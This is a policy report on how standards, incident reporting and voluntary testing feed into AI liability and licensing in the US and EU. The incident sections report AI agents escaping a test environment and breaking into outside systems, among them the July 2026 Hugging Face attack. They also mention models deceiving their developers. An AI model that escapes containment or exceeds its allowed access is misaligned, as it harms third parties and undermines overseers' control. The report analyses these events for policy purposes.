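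Sen. McNerney's office says the law carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel by establishing independent evaluations. This is good evidence that lawmakers relied on technical advice. But the law has little binding effect on developers, and technical work has not yet led to a new right to sue for Californians.

Mandatory standards would matter more in court. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts who advised Newsom that autumn want the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies. Under California's existing evidence code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law and the violation caused a harm the law was meant to prevent, to someone the law was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it acted as a careful person would have. Unless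 legislators provided otherwise, injured people could therefore use a company's violation of a mandatory test requirement to help prove negligence, even if the new law gave them no separate right to sue.

### The European Union's two directives

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive uses a similar presumption. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

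A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the type of damage that occurred. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, which should help claimants obtain test results.

A harmonised standard affects these claims only indirectly. Departing from one does not necessarily break a mandatory rule, and the *James Elliott* judgment suggests that following one would not settle a private claim. Because the AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed, a claimant can't rely on a breach of them to establish a defect until December 2027 at the earliest, although other product safety laws already apply.

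Published tests may have a stronger effect through one of the directive's defences. In most cases a manufacturer can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence depends on what the field could have known, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. Once researchers have published a practical test that finds a flaw, a developer selling a model with that flaw will find it very hard to use the defence.

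In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let them presume, under certain conditions, that a developer's breach of a relevant duty of care caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

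The withdrawal matters most for harms outside the Product Liability Directive, which covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination on its own. An applicant rejected after the recruitment tool ranked older people lower would have to sue under national law, without the withdrawn directive's help in linking a breach of the AI Act to the rejection. The EU already had a detailed AI statute and a large standards programme when the directive was withdrawn, but these were not enough to secure agreement on fault-based liability.

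### Proposals in Congress

Federal bills differ in who could enforce them. The AI LEAD Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would create a federal civil action for harm from AI systems. The copy on Congress.wiki would let both individuals and classes of people sue. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

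Other proposals use the language of liability but rely on government enforcement. In September 2026, Senate negotiators considered a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The proposal would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

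That gap would give technical bodies considerable influence. NIST and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department, so the secretary would probably turn to their tests and guidance to judge a developer's answer. A one-line duty could then become quite detailed without another vote in Congress. But the talks had stalled by 29 September, and Trump had suggested that he would not sign a bill with new AI rules (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

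The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on 19 November 2026. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations and emergency powers over dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Jacobs' office, mentions no right for injured people to sue. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they may deter a developer without compensating anyone. The outline would leave states free to adopt stronger protections, which could include liability laws.

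Another federal measure, the FRONTIER Act, would prohibit new state obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Any such clause has to deal carefully with negligence, because when a state court holds that a reasonable developer would have run a particular test, other developers will treat that test as an obligation, even though no legislature imposed it.

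These proposals are weak evidence that standards lead to liability rules. Reuters linked the September talks to AI agents hacking outside systems and to warnings from former AI company researchers. Standards might later determine what the duty requires, but there is little sign that senators proposed it because standards existed.

### Whether a standard raises care or limits liability

Standards are most likely to raise the level of care when they describe a minimum. They expose developers that skip cheap, well-known tests to liability, and they save each plaintiff from proving from scratch that such a test was possible. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that responsible developers also benefit, because good documentation reduces their exposure in court.

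A minimum standard is dangerous when the law expects nothing more. In the earlier example of the agent for power companies, if the developer runs the $2 million test, which catches 60% of flaws, $2 million of expected harm remains. A second test, costing $500,000, would prevent $1 million of that harm. But if passing the standard test gave the developer complete protection from liability, it would have no liability reason to pay for the second. Under ordinary negligence law, a court could still find the developer careless for skipping the second test.

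Strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm even if it took reasonable care, would go further. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would declare the development of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity and rule out a model's unexpected or autonomous behaviour as a defence. Developers would then have a reason to run the extra test even if no plaintiff's lawyer knew about it. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI supports this approach, arguing that companies should ask what would make their systems safe rather than which requirements they must meet.

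Critics usually object that strict liability would discourage useful innovation. The commentary replies that developers would only be paying for harm they cause. That reply is persuasive if developers also capture most of the benefits of their models, but much of that benefit may go to others. Liability of any kind also works poorly for the largest disasters. A developer with $20 billion in assets can't pay for $500 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit won't make it take the full loss into account.

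If legislators keep negligence as the test, their most important choice is how much weight to give compliance with standards. The final version of SB 813 takes a good approach: an audit counts as evidence, but it can still be argued that the developer should have done more. In its comments on OpenAI's federal blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology also rejects a blanket safe harbour and treats liability for severe harms as the backstop for the other duties.

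Any stronger protection from liability should at least be limited to the kind of harm that the standard addresses. A certificate showing that a model gives little help with bioweapons should not protect its developer from lawsuits over an attack on a power grid. Protection should also end once the developer learns of a serious hazard that the standard misses. Otherwise, if a committee is slow to update the standard, developers could remain protected long after the test has stopped working.

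Assessors' independence from the companies they assess also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. SB 813 prohibits payments that depend on an assessment's result, but it does not stop developers from choosing their verifiers, and organizations applying to be verifiers propose their own methods. The state agency's criteria will therefore have to prevent verifiers from competing for developers' business by being lenient.

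Courts also need to see what an audit found. SB 813 requires verifiers to give the state yearly summaries of their methods, but not their findings on each developer. An injured person would normally have to get those findings during a lawsuit. If a developer can tell a jury that it passed an audit while keeping the report confidential, the jury has no good way to judge whether the auditor looked for the flaw that caused the accident.

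## Incident data and the demand for rules

Incident records let people compare many accidents, whereas a lawsuit usually concerns one. People who collect these records often hope they will lead to regulation. This could happen slowly, as reports accumulate until someone notices a pattern and a regulator acts on it. It could also happen fast, when a single event alarms politicians who had given the subject little attention. People often treat these two processes as one, but only the slow one needs a collection of reports.

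John Kingdon drew a similar distinction in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how subjects reach the US government's agenda. Officials notice some problems through indicators, such as accident rates, and others through focusing events, such as crashes. Kingdon thought neither usually leads to a law unless someone has a proposal ready and the politics are favourable. Such opportunities tend to be short, and it may take years for one to arise.

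In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied how Congress responded to events such as earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills. Congress had debated oil spill liability since the mid-1970s without passing a comprehensive law, but the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Birkland also found that experts affect what happens after a disaster. Engineers and seismologists used earthquakes to press for safer buildings, but no comparable group lobbied after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. If AI is similar, technical work may have little effect on when a rule arrives and a large effect on what it requires.

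### Near misses in aviation

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an air traffic controller and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. They told their company, which had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, according to NASA (2021), a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

Within weeks of the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) moved to require airliners to carry a device that engineers had already developed to warn pilots of approaching ground. The crash also led NASA and the FAA to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 to collect reports of near misses. The idea of a national incident system had come up at the 1958 hearings on creating the FAA, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, but there was no focusing event until the crash 16 years later.

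The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself, and in six months it received none, according to AOPA, the American association of private pilots. The airline pilots' union insisted that the reports go to someone other than the regulator. NASA collects them instead, because it has no power to punish pilots. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA removes identifying details and destroys the original report.

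By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Analysts send each alert to whoever can fix the hazard. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA set out to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction. These fixes are useful but are not new rules, and NASA acknowledges that the system has no authority to correct anything itself. Its figures don't measure how often the reports contributed to a regulation, because NASA counts alerts and studies but not any regulations that followed.

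The system also depends on binding rules that already exist. Immunity attracts pilots because the FAA could otherwise fine them or suspend their licences. An AI developer that faces few penalties would gain much less from immunity. A voluntary reporting scheme for AI might therefore work better once regulation is in place than as a way to bring it about.

### Crash reports and automated driving

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, using powers Congress had already given it. NHTSA explained a year later that its earlier sources, such as press coverage and owners' complaints, had been limited and inconsistent.

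The order covers automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems, which can steer and brake but need a driver's constant attention. If the system was on within 30 seconds of a crash, the company has five days to report any crash involving a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian. Companies report many minor crashes of automated vehicles monthly. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, prepared in 2026, estimates that about 110 companies will file 9,574 reports a year.

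One investigation of Tesla is a clear case of the slow mechanism. On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million vehicles, after four reports of crashes in poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare, while Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system was in use. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists reports filed under the order as the only reason for opening the investigation. NHTSA later found nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and moved to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can seek a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. Four reports were enough because the investigators were looking for a shared cause and didn't need a reliable crash rate.

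In other cases, it is harder to tell how much the order contributed. NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by Tesla's system in October 2025, and later cited 62 complaints, 14 reports under the order and 4 media reports in a letter to the company. In May 2024 it had opened an investigation of Waymo's robotaxis after 22 reports of crashes and possible traffic violations. The order covers only crashes, so some of those reports must have come from other sources. A year after the investigation opened, Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles because a software flaw could cause them to hit gates and chains.

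Reports can also come late or leave things out. Tesla did not report a fatal November 2023 crash until the following June, and began work on a software update the next day, according to Electrek, a trade news site. NHTSA can penalise incomplete reports. In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay $1.5 million after failing to report that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

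Five years of crash data have not led NHTSA to tighten the order. In 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five and stopped requiring duplicate reports. The changes helped cut companies' estimated paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. NHTSA explained that its staff often took several days to follow up anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly about notable crashes. The data help a regulator that can already demand recalls. In most countries, no authority has comparable power over frontier models, so there may be nobody to act on even an obvious pattern in AI incidents.

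### What the AI databases count

The AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, collects public reports, mostly news stories, that people submit and editors review. It counts an event as an incident if someone alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and it groups all reports of the same event together. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which instead uses software to find and group news articles. It counts hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm, separately from incidents.

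Both collections therefore depend heavily on journalists. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

*recorded incidents* = *uses of AI* × *harms per use* × *chance that a harm becomes public*

The AI Incident Database's incident total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. A similar increase in AI use or press interest would explain this even if the technology had become no more dangerous. A fake video of a celebrity is far more likely to appear in the database than an unfair rejection by recruitment software, because the rejected applicant may never learn what happened. The database probably overrepresents incidents from English-speaking countries, and it includes failures inside AI companies only if someone discloses them.

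Despite these biases, engineers can use the databases to look up how similar systems failed, and a single well-documented case can prove that a type of harm is possible. But the incident totals are a poor basis for a rule that depends on how common a harm is.

It is hard to find a binding rule whose drafters demonstrably relied on either collection. The closest link is in the EU, where, according to Christoph, the Commission wants its draft guidance on reporting incidents to align with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework. Alignment would make reports easier to compare across borders, but the AI Act had already created the duty to report. Christoph adds that nobody has yet built the systems needed to feed incident data back into evaluations.

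California's reporting duty stems largely from a shortage of incident data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended a system for reporting adverse events, and SB 53 included one. In findings reproduced on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office, legislators justify mandatory reporting by the need for timely and accurate information. Better voluntary databases might have weakened that argument, which would have been a case of displacement.

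### Duties to report AI incidents

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency office; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests; yearly anonymised summaries from 2027 |
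| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Broadly similar |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, cut to 10 for a death and 2 for the most urgent cases | National market surveillance authority | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
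| EU AI Act and Code, systemic-risk models | The same harms, and under the Code serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on severity | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authorities must protect trade secrets |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, California said the attack fell below the reporting threshold. The attack seems to fit better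 under the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches, which have a five-day deadline, though Christoph noted in February that the EU had not fully specified its criteria for a serious incident.

A high reporting threshold saves officials from sorting through thousands of trivial reports. But it also excludes most near misses, and collecting those is the main strength of aviation reporting. Under a rule like California's, the United crew's escape in 1974 would not have counted, because nobody was hurt. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

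SB 53 also keeps developers' reports confidential but does not grant immunity. Because a report could expose them to an investigation, developers have a reason to interpret the definition of an incident narrowly. Members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal, which partly offsets this incentive. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the emergency office accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal requirements. If Congress created such requirements, a developer might not have to report the same incident twice.

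### The break-ins of 2026 and the response

In the July attack, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left the environment in which the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. People did not need an incident database to notice these events.

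Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the act directly to the incident. The bill would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

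Yet the bill might not have covered the attack, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This gap may exist because the sponsors drafted most of the text before July, as Kingdon's theory would predict, or because they wanted to avoid discouraging tests.

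Other proposals were older. A House bill of 25 June would have required developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. In September 2026 they asked congressional leaders for a vote on it, writing that the recent hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do (quoted in Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

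The incidents more plausibly prompted Hawley's bill with Senator Chris Murphy than the kill switch bill. The Hawley-Murphy bill would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), which matches what happened in July much more closely. Hawley also argued for strict developer liability at a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

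Warnings from AI company employees are another possible cause of the demand for rules. Sources told Semafor that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, largely motivated a safety bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* repeats that account but otherwise emphasises the attacks. Solender likewise traces several new efforts to the week in which AI company employees went public with their fears. The warnings might have attracted less attention without the attacks, so the two causes are difficult to separate.

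After the attack, OpenAI asked California to close a gap it had exposed in SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the state's SB 1047 in 2024. The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called the attack a "warning shot", but their joint statement asked the companies to agree on a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. They said the pact should not replace government action, which they expected to be too slow (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

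Congress had not created a federal reporting duty by early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among the leading proposals but reports no clear consensus on what could pass. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. Five months is too short to call the fast mechanism a failure. If Congress took as long as it did after the Exxon Valdez, it would pass a law in December 2027.

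### Whether the investigators made a difference

METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Its findings came too late to influence the kill switch bill, but they may have changed how legislators understood the attack. Press coverage in July had described a rogue model, but in September Hawley and Blumenthal wrote of "rogue AI agent swarms". OpenAI's report would also explain the change.

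Chris Painter of METR later testified at the Senate hearing, where he asked for more public disclosure of frontier models' capabilities and of incidents, according to Krishnan. He and Hawley drew different conclusions from the same attack. Agreeing on what happened can rule out some explanations, but legislators still have to decide whether to respond with liability, disclosure or a power to shut models down.

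In July, UK AISI disclosed nineteen events in its own tests, which made it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's mistake. Narayan later gave AISI a role in containing agents. This suggests that ministers valued its expertise, but it does not show that the nineteen events prompted his amendments.

The basic facts would probably have become public anyway, since Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and OpenAI had admitted its part before METR reported. Independent investigation matters more when a company has something to hide, but METR has no legal power to demand records. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can issue subpoenas. It can't make rules, but the transportation secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days.

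Congress has no such body for AI. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of incidents and inform Congress's response. According to Lau and colleagues, it will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. These contacts may get quick answers from companies that want to cooperate, but they are a poor substitute for a legal right to see company records.

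## From voluntary model testing to control of releases

Government testers and METR can usually examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Yet in the summer of 2026 OpenAI postponed the general release of a model because the US government asked it to. A licensing law could also have delayed the release, but Congress had not passed one.

Voluntary testing could turn into licensing in five steps:

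1. Testers gain access. Developers let a government body examine models before release, but remain free to ignore what it finds.
2. Officials set a threshold. Test results now separate the models that need special treatment from those that don't.
3. Developers wait. They hold a model back until officials have finished testing it or have said that they do not object.
4. Refusal acquires a cost. A developer that releases a model anyway can expect to lose something it values, such as government contracts or permission to export.
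5. A statute makes the practice compulsory. Release without approval becomes illegal, and developers usually gain some protection in return, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

De facto licensing consists of the third and fourth steps without the fifth. Evaluators can do most of the technical work for the first two steps, but only a government can create the pressure in the fourth.

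### Early agreements and the alarm over Mythos

The idea of licensing AI models predates government testing of them. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed them to a Senate subcommittee that May, months before the American and British institutes existed. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside help.

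In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, though neither institute could have stopped the release. Developers have also let CAISI test versions of their models without the usual safeguards, so that it can measure capabilities the safeguards would normally block.

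Some legislators wanted testing to lead to licensing. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which was still awaiting a vote in September 2026, proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The bill would bar developers from putting an advanced system on the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

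The department would also have had to plan a permanent system of oversight. According to the text on Congress.wiki, that plan had to recommend standards and licensing requirements "specifically informed by testing and evaluation data", so the senators included the spillover argument in their bill.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had more effect on the White House than the bill did. Its ability to find severe software vulnerabilities alarmed Washington, according to *Trump signs scaled back AI executive order setting 30-day voluntary safety review*. The model also helped change at least one legislator's position. Representative Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a bill that would override state AI laws. Representative Trahan, who eventually joined him, wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities motivated her, according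 to the Institute for Law & AI.

Trahan's account is unusually direct evidence that technical findings can shift political demands, since she was responding to a demonstrated capability rather than an accident. But a developer announced that capability in its own model, so her account is much weaker evidence that public testing bodies or standards committees have the same effect.

In early May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an order under which developers would release frontier models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". A draft order would have given the government 90 days of access before release. Trump abandoned that draft the same month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. He had told reporters that he did not want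 to endanger the American lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

The difference matters commercially. In September Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A 90-day wait would use up about three-quarters of that lead, and a 30-day wait about a quarter. The wait would set a developer back less if it used the time for work it had to do anyway.

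### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures only AI models' cyber capabilities and includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order therefore takes the second of the five steps.

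The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulatory body like NIST. NIST's director helps design the process but is not among the officials the order lists for the NSA to consult on the determination.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two sides can then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not before the public release. Suppose a developer gives the government access on 1 September and the partners, perhaps banks and power companies, get the model on 1 October. If they need six weeks to repair the flaws the model finds in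 their systems, the public may have to wait until the middle of November.

According to Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from using Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, which is narrower than the ban on licensing that some reports described. It does not remove the government's powers under other laws, and it could not stop Congress from creating new ones.

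Lawyers quickly began to plan for the voluntary period. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. The firm also thought the framework could become a basis for more substantial federal oversight.

The classified benchmark is a mixed success for people who work on evaluation methods. It gives a test real influence over releases, but outside researchers can't criticise its method, and a plaintiff could hardly use it to show what a reasonable developer would have done. Open technical work may have helped the agencies design the benchmark, but this would be very hard to prove.

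### What developers did

That summer the administration also used a much stronger tool, placing export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted them around the start of July, ending what *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls a standoff. Export controls can require a company to get official permission before it supplies a product abroad or, in many cases, to foreign citizens inside the country. This is a serious restriction on a model that the developer wants to sell worldwide.

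OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. It showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and at the government's request it started with a preview for a small group of partners, having told officials who was taking part. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes a post in which Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead with a broad launch.

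The voluntary framework was due on 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Information reported on 27 July that the White House had shared a draft with the leading developers and that they were giving feedback. More than two months later, the administration had still not published the framework, according to Conner's (2026) Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Conner found it unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to the text and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

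One can reasonably argue that the arrangement is still voluntary. The order contains no penalty for refusing access, and no court could fine OpenAI for ignoring a request to limit a launch. In November, Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* still described the federal approach as largely voluntary and industry-led. A company may also agree to a request because it shares the government's concern or wants to stay on good terms with an important customer.

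But Altman's post makes it hard to describe the GPT-5.6 launch as a free choice. OpenAI wanted to release the model widely, changed its plan at the government's request and expanded access after the government agreed, so the third step had clearly happened in at least this case.

The fourth step is less certain. The Center for American Progress considers it certain that OpenAI had noticed how the government treated Anthropic. That is very likely, but it doesn't show that OpenAI acted because of the threat. The episode does show that the government can restrict a developer without relying on the order, whatever its reasons for the controls. A stronger test would be if a developer released a covered model against official advice. "Voluntary" would be a fair description if the government did nothing, while Conner's term would be much more accurate if new export controls followed.

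De facto licensing has disadvantages for developers too. A licensing statute would normally set criteria and a deadline, and let a rejected applicant appeal. Section 5(c) of the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thought a review was taking too long could not rely on the order in court.

### The September accord

In September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia joined Trump in signing a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. According to AP, the accord left open the possibility of later regulation but consisted mostly of voluntary measures, and Trump has encouraged the industry's "self-policing".

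According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), officials met the signatories on 3 December to agree on dates. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for internal controls. These controls should, among other things, stop models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

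The statement presents the dates as the companies' own commitments, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the December date as a deadline that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, set for developers. These accounts could both be accurate if the companies agreed to dates that officials had proposed. Either way, the accord does not control releases, because even if an auditor finds that a model is dangerous, the company decides what to do about it.

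Bloomberg had reported in July that administration officials were considering an independent body to vet AI models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires most US brokers to join it, and it can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could preserve much of the industry's role while adding the enforcement that the accord lacks.

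Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders about the companies' earlier promises of transparency. They welcomed the promises but objected that they were "ultimately only voluntary", and asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set standards. Senator Adam Schiff reached the same conclusion in October, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. He argued, much as Anthropic had when it endorsed SB 53, that competition makes voluntary caution hard to sustain.

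### Federal bills and the power to block

Three federal proposals would take the fifth step in different ways. Obernolte and Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act, and Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer proposed the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

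| Arrangement | Who tests | Who can stop a release | What the developer must meet | Stage and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order itself | No safety standard; the benchmark only identifies covered models | Signed June 2026; framework due 1 August |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a government licence | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Requirements for the developer's own safety framework, but no binding federal safety standards | Introduced July 2026, since revised; three sets of rules on 180-day deadlines |
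| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The government, by withholding approval | Approval before it releases an advanced model | Introduced by early December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce secretary | Safety standards that the government sets | Discussion draft, December 2026; emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months |

The emergency power and the 180-day deadlines in the FRONTIER row come from the July version. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for companies that disobey, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The power would also cover models that a company uses only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.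 The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) also describes licences, but for the verifiers rather than the models.

The choice between an emergency power and a licence matters most when test results are ambiguous. Suppose testers find some evidence that a model could attack a power grid, but aren't sure. Under MONITOR's licence, the developer bears the burden of that uncertainty because it can't release the model until it obtains approval. Under FRONTIER's emergency power, much of the burden falls on the public because the developer can release the model unless the commerce secretary has grounds to call the risk imminent and catastrophic.

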